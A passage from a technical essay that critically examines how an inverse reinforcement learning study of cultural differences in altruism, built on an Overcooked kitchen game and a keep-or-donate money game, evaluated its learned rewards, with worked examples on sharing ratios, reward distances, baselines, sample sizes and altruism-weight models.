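They divide the average for a path to the bridge by the average for a path to the chef's own pot:

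sharing ratio = ART(sharing path) / ART(cooking path)

They interpret a higher ratio as a stronger preference for helping.

### The six-layout result

The 2023 preprint by Oliveira and colleagues gives the ratio for each group's reward in each kitchen.

| Kitchen | Sharing route compared with cooking route | White players' reward | Latino players' reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shorter | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
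| Layout 1 | Shorter | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Layout 2 | Shorter | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Layout 3 | Shorter | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Layout 4 | Longer | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Layout 5 | About equal | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Layout 6 | Longer | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The reward learned from Latino players has the higher ratio in every layout. Both groups' ratios are fairly high where helping is the shorter route, and most are lower where it isn't. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that an agent can use the learned reward to guide its behaviour in new layouts without further training.

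Layout 6 doesn't fit this pattern. Sharing takes longer than cooking there, yet the Latino players' reward gets 0.81, the highest ratio in the table. That is above the 0.78 that the reward fitted only to altruistic traces gets in the original kitchen. Oliveira and colleagues do not comment on this, and they give no ratios for the altruistic and non-altruistic rewards in the new layouts, so readers cannot tell whether 0.81 is high for layout 6.

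Nobody played the six layouts, so the table compares one learned reward with another, not with human play. It is also unclear which paths the researchers scored. According to the article, the paths came from participants' traces, but according to a caption, the ratios for the original kitchen came from the behaviour of the trained agents. Neither explanation covers the new layouts, where the onion store and counters have moved and an old trace may run into a wall. The methods section mentions starting positions for training in "the different layouts", which could mean that the researchers trained agents there, but according to the results section there was no further training. Oliveira and colleagues have published their code and data, which somebody could use to settle the question.

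### What the ratio measures

In the original kitchen, the ratio puts the four rewards in the expected order: 0.43 for the non-altruistic traces, 0.45 for White players, 0.65 for Latino players and 0.78 for the altruistic traces. The distances between them are less plausible. On the scale from 0.43 to 0.78, the Latino players' reward is 63 per cent of the way to the altruistic traces, which always share, and the White players' reward is 6 per cent of the way. But based on the Round 1 averages and three onions per soup, Latino players gave away only about 7 per cent of the onions they used and White players about 4 per cent.

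A ratio below 1 means that the cooking path has the higher average reward. All the ratios are below 1, so an agent that chose by average reward would always cook, even with the reward fitted only to altruistic traces, all of which end at the bridge. Oliveira and colleagues say the ratios don't reach 0 and 1 because both paths share features, such as the chef having an onion. This may explain why the lowest ratio is above 0, but ratios can exceed 1, and a reward that favours sharing should have one that does.

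One possible explanation is that the raw rewards are negative at every step. If the reward is −0.5 for each of the three steps to the bridge and −0.4 for each of the six steps to the pot, the bridge has the worse average but the better total, −1.5 against −2.4. The agent would then share because the route is short, and the ratio would not show this.

Averaging per step can also cause the opposite error. Suppose the sharing path has rewards of 0, 0 and 0.9, and the cooking path has five zeros and a 1. The averages are 0.30 and 0.167, so the ratio is 1.8 regardless of the discount factor γ, which suggests a strong preference for sharing. But an agent that handles one onion and doesn't discount would cook, because 1 is more than 0.9. With discounting, it would cook if γ were above about 0.965 and share if γ were lower.

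Comparing rewards per step makes sense when a player can start again as soon as she finishes, as in the toy model. In a real kitchen she has to walk back to the onion store first. If that took four steps from either place, the ratio in the example would fall from 1.8 to about 1.3. Dividing by the number of steps also makes the ratio depend on distance even when the reward is the same. If only the last step of each path earns anything, the ratio equals w × c/s, where w is the value of sharing relative to cooking, c is the length of the cooking route and s is the length of the sharing route. The ratio therefore rises whenever the sharing route gets relatively shorter, whatever the players value. This makes the higher ratios in layouts 1 to 3 weak evidence that the rewards captured how people trade generosity against effort.

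Potential shaping can move the ratio from below 1 to above 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sharing path has rewards of 0 and 0.8 and the cooking path 0 and 1.0, so the ratio is 0.8. If the state in which the onion has just landed on the bridge is given a potential of 0.4, with no discounting, arriving there earns an extra 0.4 and the next move loses it, so the best policy doesn't change. But the scored path stops at the bridge and includes only the gain, so its rewards become 0 and 1.2, and the ratio becomes 1.2. A reward that depends only on the state, like the one in the kitchen study, allows little exact shaping, so this problem mainly affects rewards learned by other methods.

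Both examples leave out the min-max scaling, which can change the ratio a great deal. Oliveira and colleagues say they apply it "per trajectory step", but not which set of rewards supplies the minimum and maximum. If the set is every state in the kitchen, multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the ratio, but the ratio does depend on the lowest reward. In the example with a ratio of 1.8, the rewards run from 0 to 1, so scaling changes nothing. If a square that neither path crosses had a reward of −1, scaling would turn each 0 into 0.5 and the 0.9 into 0.95, and the ratio would fall to 1.11. Two groups could therefore get different ratios because of that square.

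Scaling each path's rewards by that path's own minimum and maximum removes the information the ratio is meant to capture. The rewards on the sharing path become 0, 0 and 1, and the ratio is 2 whether the onion on the bridge is worth 0.9 or 0.01. In the shaping example, the ratio would be 1 both before and after shaping. Without scaling, negative rewards could make the ratio meaningless, which may be why the researchers used it. Reporting what a re-optimised agent does would avoid the problem.

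### Comparing decisions with people's decisions

The most direct check is to have people play the variant and compare how often they share with how often the agent does. Joseph (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, reports something similar, but for the game in which the researchers recorded the demonstrations. She quotes Andrew Meltzoff, one of the researchers, who says that the team had the AI play this game and that the agents trained on Latino and altruistic data were more generous. The article gives no counts.

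Oliveira and colleagues suggest comparing their agents' predictions with what people do in a separate game about giving away money, and say that a mismatch would mean the AI was culturally misaligned. The same test would work in the six kitchens, where the researchers could apply the learned features without reinterpreting them.

A tester has to control the order in which people play. In the kitchen study, players who received help in Round 2 shared about twice as many onions per soup in Round 3, while players who received none hardly changed. A player who tries a variant after a round with a helpful partner may therefore share more because of that help rather than the layout. It is safer to test each variant on new players from the same groups, on the same side of the kitchen and with the same program as the second chef.

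Matching the average rate is a weak test, because several explanations may predict similar averages. Instead, each candidate can give a probability for every choice, and the tester can add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made. If people share 26 per cent of their onions, a candidate that predicts 26 per cent scores about 0.032 higher per choice than one that predicts 16 per cent. Over 260 choices, that difference makes the recordings several thousand times more probable under the better candidate. The score is also higher for a reward that correctly predicts when people share more, such as when the other chef is standing at the bridge.

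### Regret under a known reward

Regret is a more informative measure of damage. Testers cannot calculate it for real players, but they can for invented ones:

1. Write down a reward and a choice sharpness β.
2. Simulate players with that reward in the training game, with as many players and as many onions per player as in the real study.
3. Run the whole fitting procedure on the simulated recordings.
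4. Re-optimise in each variant and score the resulting policy by the invented reward.
5. Subtract that score from the best possible one.

The simulated players behave exactly as the method assumes, so if regret is high even for them, a good result with real players is probably luck.

Regret depends on the variant. In the toy model, if the true player is the careful one, who values a shared onion at 0.9, and the fitted value is 0.27, regret in the training kitchen is zero because cooking is best under both rewards. When the sharing route is halved, an agent with the fitted reward still cooks and earns 0.20 less per step than the 0.45 it would earn by sharing.

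Other errors cause no regret. If the true value is 0.27 and the fitted value is −1, the agent cooks in all five kitchens of the toy model, which is the right choice in each. The regret is zero even though the fitted reward wrongly implies that a generous player dislikes sharing. Regret alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the fitting has found what players value.

Villin and colleagues' theorem on transfer to unseen environments helps in judging whether low regret in a particular variant means much. It uses a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment lie outside those that the training environments revealed. When this number is close to 0, the training game has already revealed most of what matters in the variant. Low regret is more impressive when the number is close to 1, although it might also be luck, since the recordings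 then contain little information about the aspects that matter.

### Distances between rewards

A tester can also compare two rewards directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because shaping and rescaling can make equivalent rewards look very different. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to solve this problem. As *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes it out, EPIC first replaces each reward r with a corrected version:

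C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

Here A, S and S′ are an action and two states drawn at random, and E is the average over the draws. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the first term in the brackets contributes −γΦ(s′), the second contributes Φ(s), and the remaining averages cancel one another. The corrected reward is therefore the same with or without shaping. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards and turns it into a distance:

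d = √(1 − ρ) / √2

The EPIC distance is 0 when the two rewards rise and fall together exactly, about 0.71 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls it a pseudometric because two different rewards can have a distance of 0. In the shaping example, the rewards with sharing ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 have a distance of 0.

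For rewards that depend only on the state, the correction simplifies to γ(r(s′) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward over all states. The EPIC distance between two groups' rewards in the kitchen study would therefore depend only on the correlation between the two networks' outputs on the same list of states, and would take minutes to calculate.

The EPIC paper proves that a small EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one limits the regret of policies that are optimal for the learned reward. In its experiments, this distance also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in unseen environments. The paper recommends reporting EPIC alongside policy-based measures, which is sensible because EPIC can miss differences that matter for human behaviour.

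In the preprint, for example, if onions in the chef's own pot count as 1, an onion on the bridge had a value of 0.38 in the Latino players' reward and 0.12 in the White players' reward, and the other chef having an onion had a value of 0.27 and 0.08. If these were the rewards for three equally common situations (our simplification), the correlation between the groups would be 0.995 and the distance about 0.05. The groups would look almost identical because both value cooking far more than the other two situations, even though the study is about the difference in the two smaller values.

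The EPIC distance also doesn't depend on the size of a reward. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but makes a noisy player more consistent. In the toy model, doubling both rewards while keeping β fixed would reduce sharing in the training kitchen from 16 per cent to under 4 per cent, and the EPIC distance would still be 0.

A further weakness is that EPIC draws states at random without checking whether one can lead to the other. A chef moves one square at a time, but EPIC may include the reward for a jump across the kitchen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates learned rewards outside the data they were trained on, where their values can be inaccurate. It proposes another distance, DARD, which uses a transition model to choose more realistic next states. Unrealistic transitions matter most when rewards depend on the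 next state. The kitchen study's state-only rewards avoid this problem, but they can still be evaluated in states that nobody ever reached.

STARC, a later family of distances, also uses the transition function. It treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping, by scale, or in how they spread the same expected reward over the possible next states. A difference of the last kind that is harmless in one kitchen may matter in another, as Skalse and colleagues showed. A transfer test should therefore compute such a distance with the variant's transitions. With the training game's transitions, the distance could be 0 for two rewards that lead to different decisions in the new kitchen.

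None of these distances can show that a reward matches a real player's, because there is no true reward to compare it with. They are more useful for comparing fitted rewards with each other. If two rewards fitted to different halves of the Latino players are as far apart as the rewards fitted to Latino and White players, the difference between the groups may be noise.

### Baselines

A learned reward may agree well with people without improving on a simpler explanation. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that copying each group with supervised learning would also reproduce that group's average behaviour, similar to their result in the original kitchen. Their case for IRL depends on the new situations, but they did not test a copied policy in any of the six layouts.

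Three baselines are worth running in every variant:

- *Behaviour cloning* trained on raw positions. It shows what the old movements achieve in the new kitchen, and often this will be little more than walking into counters.
- *A copied policy with portable features*. It takes inputs such as the direction of the pot, the number of steps to the bridge and whether the other chef has an onion, and outputs an action. It can follow a pot that has moved, so it is a much tougher rival than cloning from positions.
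- *A plain selfish reward*, which gives credit for onions in the player's own pot and nothing for sharing. The tester re-optimises it in the variant with the same optimiser as the learned reward and, if the prediction is a rate, chooses β so that it matches the sharing rate in the training game.

In the toy model, the selfish player has w = 0 and β = 6.6, and shares 16 per cent of her onions in the training game purely by mistake. The table compares her with the mildly generous player, who stands in for the learned reward, and with a policy that copies the old sharing rate.

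| Kitchen | Learned reward (w = 0.27) | Selfish reward (w = 0) | Copied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training game | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Both routes doubled | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| Sharing route halved | 26% | 16% | 16% |
| Sharing route doubled | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| Cooking route doubled | 37% | 30% | 16% |

When the cooking route is doubled, the learned reward predicts that sharing will more than double, and the copied policy predicts no change. But the selfish reward predicts most of the same rise. A longer route makes cooking less attractive, so a player shares by mistake more often, whether or not she cares about the other chef. If people shared 37 per cent of their onions with the longer route, only 7 of the 21 extra percentage points would be evidence of altruism. Halving the sharing route is a cleaner test, because the copied policy and the selfish reward both predict no change.

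The policy with portable features needs varied training data. If every onion in the training game came from the same store, its distances to the bridge and the pot never varied, so the policy can't have learned how distance affects the choice to share. It would probably predict about 16 per cent in every kitchen. With recordings from a second kitchen, it might predict the variants as well as the learned reward does. That would show that successful prediction in those variants doesn't require inferring a reward.

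### How many players and how many fits

The Latino players' reward had the higher ratio in all seven kitchens, including the original, but for comparing the groups this is closer to one test than to seven, because the same two rewards produced every result. If the fitting had accidentally given the Latino players' reward a higher value for sharing, that would have raised its ratio in every kitchen. The gap between the groups supports this reading, as it is between 0.15 and 0.21 in six of the seven kitchens. The chance of the same reward leading in all seven therefore can't be taken as 1 in 128, which assumes that the kitchens are independent tests and that either reward is equally likely to come out ahead in each.

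A tester can measure how much of the gap is chance by repeating the fit:

1. Draw 110 Latino and 190 White players at random from the original groups, allowing the same player to appear more than once.
2. Fit a new reward to each group's traces, from new random starting weights.
3. Derive decisions from both rewards in every variant.
4. Repeat, ideally a few hundred times, and report the range of the gap in each variant.

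The draw has to select players rather than traces. Changing only the starting weights takes less work, but it shows only how unstable the training is, not how much the result depends on who took part. Shuffling the group labels among the players and refitting is another useful check. If shuffled groups often produce gaps of 0.2, the original gap is weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

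The number of people who play the variants matters as much. Oliveira and colleagues chose their sample of 300 with a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. They aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the groups as large as the one in their first 100 participants. This was appropriate for the experiment with people, but it doesn't show how many players are needed to learn a reliable reward or to test one in a new kitchen.

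In the toy model, the learned reward predicts that halving the sharing route will raise sharing from 16 to 26 per cent. The usual formula for the number of independent choices needed in each kitchen, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.16 and p₂ = 0.26, this gives 7.84 × 0.327 / 0.01, or about 256 choices. A slightly more exact formula gives 260. If the tester treats 16 per cent as a fixed prediction and records choices only in the variant, about 120 are enough.

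Smaller differences take far more choices to detect. In the kitchen with the doubled cooking route, separating the learned reward's 37 per cent from the selfish reward's 30 per cent would take about 700 choices per condition. Detecting the difference between the cultural groups would take about 900 independent choices from each group, if they gave away 7 and 4 per cent of their onions in a variant, roughly as they did in Round 1.

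Choices by the same player are not independent, which raises these numbers further. The correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per player and ρ is now the correlation between choices by the same player. With ten choices per player, as in the kitchen study, and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the 260 choices would become about 730, from 73 players. With ρ = 0.5, the tester would need about 143 players. The higher figure may be closer to the truth, since sharing in Round 1 varied so much from player to player.

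Even at 73 players per condition, testing both groups in all seven kitchens would take about 1,000 people, more than three times the original sample. Testing only one or two kitchens where the learned reward and the baselines differ by at least 10 percentage points would take fewer people.

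## Carrying the reward into a different game

Oliveira and colleagues scored paths in the six altered kitchens but trained no new agents there. They trained new agents on the learned values in one other setting, a money game they call "keep or donate". They describe the kitchens as first-order generalisation, in which the task stays the same but its details change. The money game is meant to show second-order generalisation, in which the new task has few or no surface similarities with the old one.

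### The keep-or-donate game

Two agents each have a balance of money in arbitrary units. The AI agent starts with 5 units and the other agent with 2. At every timestep, each agent pays an expense of 1 unit (with probability 0.8) or 2 units (with probability 0.2). A payday comes every 6, 8 or 10 timesteps, when the AI agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the other agent receives 2. The payday interval and the AI agent's income are random, with each option equally likely. At each timestep, the AI agent decides whether to keep its balance or donate 1 unit. An episode lasts 100 timesteps.

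The AI agent's income barely covers its expenses. If each payday brings a new draw, it earns an average of 10 units every 8 timesteps, or 1.25 per timestep, and spends an average of 1.2. Over an episode, this margin adds up to about 5 units, but random variation in salaries, paydays and expenses has a standard deviation of about 17. The first payday comes after 6 timesteps, so an agent that starts with 5 units always runs out before then, even if it gives nothing away. The other agent earns only 0.25 units per timestep and faces the same expenses, so without help it has no money most of the time.

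Oliveira and colleagues reused two values from the kitchen game. The value of having onions in one's own pot became the value of "I have the resource", and the value of the other chef having an onion became the value of "other agent has the resource". They also added a penalty of −1, which was not learned from players' behaviour, whenever the AI agent's balance is zero. At each timestep, the AI agent receives 1 if it has any money and −1 if it has none, plus w if the other agent has any money.

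| Agent | Own value | Weight on the other agent, w | Donates if the chance of missing the unit is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 1 | 0 | never |
| White | 1 | 0.08 | 4% |
| Latino | 1 | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The last column is a rough calculation and does not come from the study. Suppose the other agent has nothing. A donated unit keeps it supplied for about one timestep, which is worth w to the AI agent. The donation hurts the AI agent only if it later runs out of money one timestep sooner for lack of that unit. It then receives −1 for that timestep instead of 1, a loss of 2. If the chance of this is p, the expected loss is 2p, so donating is worthwhile when p is less than w/2.

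The fully altruistic agent values an onion in its own pot as much as one in the other chef's hands. This is odd because it learned only from traces that ended at the bridge, where people gave onions away, so it might be expected to care less about its own pot.

### Training and results

The researchers trained each agent with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated long-run values for each action in each state and updates it after every move. The state was the two agents' balances. Training ran for 100,000 episodes. The learning rate, which controls how far each move can change the table, started at 0.5 and halved every 5,000 episodes. Each agent began by choosing all its moves at random, and the share of random moves fell by 0.00002 per episode until it reached 10 per cent.

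The researchers then ran each trained agent for 100 episodes. The Latino agent donated more often than the White agent. The article shows the donation rates in a bar chart but gives no figures in the text, so the size of the gap is hard to compare with anything else. In the example episodes, the agents tended to donate more when they had a high balance and the other agent had run out.

The rough calculation predicts this pattern. A rich agent is unlikely to miss one unit, so the White and Latino agents should both donate when rich and keep their money when poor. They should differ only at the balances in between, where the chance of missing the unit is between 4 and 13.5 per cent. The non-altruistic agent never gains by donating, but when rich it loses almost nothing, so a small error in its table could still lead it to donate.

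### Why the order was settled in advance

Most of this result follows from the weights alone. Let A be an AI agent's expected total reward from its own balance under some policy, including the penalty, and let B be the expected number of timesteps in which the other agent has money. If the training discounts later rewards, both totals are discounted too. An agent with weight w tries to maximise A + wB.

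Suppose that one agent has weight w₁ and its best policy gives totals A₁ and B₁, and another has weight w₂ and its best policy gives A₂ and B₂. Each policy must do at least as well as the other by its own agent's standard:

A₁ + w₁B₁ ≥ A₂ + w₁B₂

A₂ + w₂B₂ ≥ A₁ + w₂B₁

Adding the two lines cancels A₁ and A₂, and rearranging what is left gives

(w₁ − w₂)(B₁ − B₂) ≥ 0

If w₁ is greater than w₂, B₁ can't be less than B₂. So once the researchers had entered 0.27 for the Latino agent and 0.08 for the White agent, the Latino agent's best policy had to keep the other agent supplied for at least as long as the White agent's best policy did. Any two numbers in the same order, even made-up ones, would have given this result.

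The argument doesn't depend on the salaries, the expenses or the subject of the game. It also holds if the agents can choose only among policies based solely on the two balances, as they did here. The same two inequalities imply that the Latino agent gives up between 0.08 and 0.27 of its own reward for each additional timestep in which it keeps the other agent supplied.

The proof concerns how long the other agent has money, while the researchers counted donations, a closely related measure. If balances cannot fall below zero, a donated unit gives an agent with nothing a full extra timestep with money, but gives an agent that already has money only about 0.8 of a timestep, because a single expense of 2 can use up two units. A more altruistic agent could therefore keep the other agent supplied for slightly longer with fewer, better-timed donations. But if its donations provide over a quarter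 more timesteps with money than another agent's, it must also have donated more units. Discounting, and donated units left unspent at the end of an episode, weaken this limit slightly.

Q-learning may not have found the best policies. The learning rate had fallen to about 0.001 by the time the share of random moves reached 10 per cent, after 45,000 episodes, so most of the learning took place while the agents were acting largely at random. An agent that donates at random gives away about half a unit per timestep while it has money, so it is usually poor and rarely reaches the high balances at which the choice matters most. The agents also couldn't tell how long it had been since the last payday, which affects how risky a donation is. Either problem could have changed the order, but evidently neither did.

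### What could have counted against the claim

A reversed order would have pointed to a fault in the training, not to a failure of the kitchen rewards to capture the players' generosity. Equal donation rates would have shown that the game was too coarse to separate weights of 0.08 and 0.27, since the inequality allows a tie. The experiment ruled out a tie, which is modest evidence that the gap between the two weights is large enough to change behaviour in this game.

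The third appendix reports three extra runs, which Oliveira and colleagues describe as confirming the results. One doubled the episode length to 200 timesteps. The other two changed the chance of a 2-unit expense from 0.2 to 0.1 and to 0.3, which changes the average expense to 1.1 and 1.3. When the average is 1.3, the AI agent spends more than it earns. The runs are sensible checks on the software and on Q-learning, but they all used the same weights and the same mapping from onions to money. Since the inequality holds whatever the expenses are, the runs add little evidence that a human value carried over.

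Varying the weights would be more informative, for instance by using rewards refitted to resampled groups of players. If the White players' weight came out higher in many of the refits, the order of the donations would usually reverse in those refits too. Varying the penalty would show how much the rates depend on a number the researchers supplied. With a penalty of −c, the rough threshold becomes w/(1 + c). Without any penalty, the White agent would donate when the chance of missing the unit was below 8 per cent, and the Latino agent when it was below 27 per cent. With a penalty of −3, these thresholds would fall to 2 and about 7 per cent.

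Testing the claim requires a prediction that people's behaviour could contradict. One candidate is the donation rate. Another is the balance at which a player starts to give, since the two weights imply different tolerances for risk. Nobody has yet collected such data from the two groups, and Oliveira and colleagues list this as future work. If the prediction failed, it could mean either that the weights don't describe the players or that the step from onions to money is wrong.

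### From onions to money

Oliveira and colleagues made the association between onions and money by hand, assuming that an agent could recognise an onion as one kind of resource and money as another. They warn that hand-made features can introduce bias and hinder generalisation.

Their mapping treats the two agents differently. The natural counterpart to "other agent has onion" is "agent has onion", which is also an input to the kitchen reward, but the researchers used "onions in pot" instead. An onion in the pot can no longer be given away and is on its way to becoming soup, so it is more like money already spent on oneself than money in hand. The researchers published values for only three features, and "agent has onion" isn't one of them, so readers can't work out what the more symmetrical mapping would have predicted.

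The mapping also records only whether an agent has money, so an agent with 15 units gets the same reward for its own balance as an agent with 1. Extra money is useful to a rich agent only as insurance, so it loses little reward by giving some away. If the AI agent instead received a reward of 1 per timestep for each unit it held and w for each unit the other agent held, then with w = 0.27, donating a unit would increase its reward only if the unit lasted nearly four times as long with the other agent. The other agent is poorer and spends its money sooner, so the Latino and White agents would both keep almost everything.

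Villin and Dimitrakakis instead apply the altruism weight, λ, to the other player's whole reward, so an agent maximises its own reward plus λ times its partner's. In the money game, the other agent would then presumably receive the same penalty for running out as the AI agent does. Keeping the other agent supplied for one timestep would be worth 2w instead of w, which would double the risk the AI agent should accept.

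Another possibility is that players value the act of giving. The closest feature in the kitchen is an onion on the bridge, which has a higher value in the Latino players' reward than in the White players'. An agent with this motive would get the reward for each donation, whether or not the other agent needed the money. The Latino agent would again accept more risk than the White agent. The table gives rough thresholds for the other mappings.

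| What the weight applies to | White agent donates if the risk is below | Latino agent donates if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Other agent has any money (the study's mapping) | 4% | 13.5% |
| Other agent's whole reward, including the penalty | 8% | 27% |
| Size of the other agent's balance | almost never donates | almost never donates |

None of these mappings puts the White agent ahead, so the order of the results doesn't help in choosing between them. But they predict different amounts of giving, and the mapping based on the act of giving also predicts donations to an agent that already has plenty. A tester who had written down the candidate mappings beforehand could therefore compare these predictions with people's choices.

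An altruism experiment can fail when the computer has to learn what is good for the other player, as Villin and Dimitrakakis showed in a simulated kitchen where three chefs work two to a shift. They inferred the chefs' own rewards from anti-social demonstrations, then replaced one chef with an AI agent that maximised that chef's inferred reward plus λ times the teammate's. Because they had written the true rewards, they could measure whether the teammate benefited as λ rose. With a competing method, MAMQL, the teammate did no better and sometimes did worse.

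This does not contradict the inequality, which guarantees only that the teammate's *inferred* reward won't fall as λ rises. If the inference is wrong, a more altruistic agent can do more of something the teammate doesn't want. Oliveira and colleagues' game could not fail in this way, because they defined what counted as good for the other agent.

The paper describes the work fairly cautiously. It uses the donation game to illustrate how the values "can potentially be used" in another scenario, assuming that somebody or something can generalise the features. It calls the study a proof of concept and notes that features built for *Overcooked* may not suit other problems. The University of Washington's announcement goes further, presenting the donation game as a check on whether the agents had learned "a general set of values for altruism". In the announcement, Rajesh Rao, the study's senior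 author, refers to "proof-of-concept demonstrations" and expects the method to scale with more data. More data of the same kind would make the weights more precise, but it would not show whether an onion in a pot corresponds to money in the bank.

### Learning what a value refers to

A tester could try to learn the mapping too. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two things that the kitchen reward combines. One is the grounding of a value, a function that measures how well a situation or action accords with it. The other is the agent's value system, which is how much weight the agent gives to each value. Their model has one reward for each value, and an agent's overall reward is a weighted sum:

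R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + …

R₁, R₂ and so on are the groundings, and the weights differ between agents. In the keep-or-donate game, the groundings would be "I have the resource" and "other agent has the resource", both written by hand, and w₂ would be 0.08 or 0.27. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with only the names of the relevant values and learn both the groundings and the weights. They combine IRL with preference-based learning, which fits a reward to comparisons between pairs of recordings.

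They evaluate the method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The groundings are especially hard to learn in the firefighting case. In the road case, the weights are hard to learn because the values are correlated. For example, if the safest road were usually also the fastest, a driver who took it would reveal little about whether she cared about safety or speed. The kitchen has a similar problem, since the other chef usually picks up an onion left on the bridge.

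Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect explicit values to help an AI system stay aligned under varying conditions. But the evaluation they outline covers learning values within each simulation and does not carry a grounding from one to the other, so it is better evidence that groundings and weights can be learned separately than that either will transfer.

The separation suggests a better version of the money experiment. A tester could ground generosity in both games by showing people pairs of recordings from the kitchen and from the money game, and asking which recording in each pair is more generous. The tester would then learn each group's weight from kitchen play alone and predict how much its members donate. The people judging the recordings could not be the ones whose donations the tester wanted to predict, or the new game would no longer be a fair test.

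Some of the pairs would have to include an act from each game, for example by asking whether leaving an onion on the bridge is more generous than giving away 1 unit of money. Comparisons within each game can rank its acts by generosity, but they can't set an exchange rate between onions and money. Oliveira and colleagues in effect set that rate by hand when they made a timestep with an onion in the pot worth the same as a timestep with money in hand. The rate affects how much the agents donate, but not the order of their donations.

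## Changing partners to separate altruism from self-interest

Oliveira and colleagues interpret the 0.27 that they carried into the money game as concern for the other chef, but a player who just enjoys passing onions could produce the same recordings. One-player games don't have this problem. Changing the partner addresses it more directly than moving the counters does.

### Two reasons to pass an onion

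In the toy model, let the value of sharing an onion be w = p + λq, where p is the player's own enjoyment of sharing it, q is what her partner gains from it, and λ is her altruism weight. The mildly generous player has w = 0.27 and β = 9.05, and shares 16 per cent of her onions when both routes take four steps. Suppose her first partner gains 1 from each onion, and her second gains nothing because he doesn't want soup. Many combinations of p and λ give w = 0.27 with the first partner, and the table shows three.

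| Player | Enjoyment, p | Altruism weight, λ | Shares with first partner | Shares with second partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes passing onions | 0.27 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Cares about the partner | 0 | 0.27 | 16% | 9% |
| Likes passing onions, wishes the partner ill | 0.77 | −0.5 | 16% | 37% |

Observing these players with only the first partner cannot distinguish them, however long they play. With the second partner, w equals p, so the sharing rate determines p, and the difference between the two values of w is λ. This calculation requires knowing what each partner gains, which researchers usually don't know. Villin and Dimitrakakis showed that an observer can also infer the partners' gains by watching the partners play with other people.

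### The altruism-weight model

Their model gives each player i a private reward rᵢ, which depends on the state and the player's own action, and an altruism weight λᵢ. In a group of n players, player i tries to maximise

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other players' private rewards)

A player with a weight of 0 is selfish. In a pair, a player with a weight of 1 values her partner's reward as much as her own, and one with a weight of −1 values her partner's loss as much as her own gain. Two players with a weight of 1 pursue the same total reward, as they do under the original *Overcooked* scoring. If both have a weight of −1, one player's gain is the other's loss.

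Each player's best action depends on what the others do, so the model also needs a rule for how they respond to one another. Villin and Dimitrakakis use a quantal response equilibrium, in which every player makes noisy best responses to everybody else:

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q̄ᵢ(s, a))

Q̄ᵢ(s, a) is the long-run value to player i of taking action a, averaged over the other players' likely choices. In equilibrium, all the players' probabilities satisfy this rule at once.

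The noise helps to identify rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) show in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if players never make mistakes, a single equilibrium can fit many sets of rewards, some of which would change the nature of the game. Freihaut and Ramponi add noise partly because it gives each set of rewards a unique equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis also rely on this uniqueness.

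However, the equilibrium seems to be unique only when there is enough noise. Suppose two chefs meet in a corridor and each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right. If β is 4, in one equilibrium each keeps left 98 per cent of the time, and in another each keeps right 98 per cent of the time. A tester who derives behaviour for a variant from the rewards could therefore arrive at either equilibrium, although an observer can still infer rewards from the chefs' recorded play.

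### What a second partner settles

Villin and Dimitrakakis first suppose that the observer knows every player's weight and watches a single group. For a pair, the recorded probabilities satisfy

(1/β) ln πᵢ(a | s) = rᵢ(s, a) + λᵢ r̄ₖ(s) + γ Σ Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

Here r̄ₖ(s) is the partner's average private reward in state s, and Tᵢ gives the transitions that player i faces when the partner plays as recorded. This is Cao and colleagues' formula with an altruism term added. The observer doesn't know Vᵢ, so potential shaping still leaves the private reward ambiguous, even though the weight is known.

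When the weight is unknown, a change in the private reward can offset a change in the weight. The partner's reward depends on the state and the partner's own action, so the altruism term is the same for every action that player i could take in state s. An observer can therefore raise λᵢ by 0.5 and lower rᵢ by 0.5 × r̄ₖ(s) in every state without changing the right-hand side. If the partner is selfish, neither player's behaviour changes, so an observer cannot determine λᵢ from any amount of play by this pair.

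A second partner usually rules out this trade. The player has the same private reward with both partners, but the trade would require subtracting 0.5 times the first partner's average reward in one pair and 0.5 times the second partner's in the other. Another possible trade is to double λᵢ and halve the partner's private reward. This fails once the observer has also watched the partner in two groups, because the observer can then infer the size of that reward from the partner's own choices.

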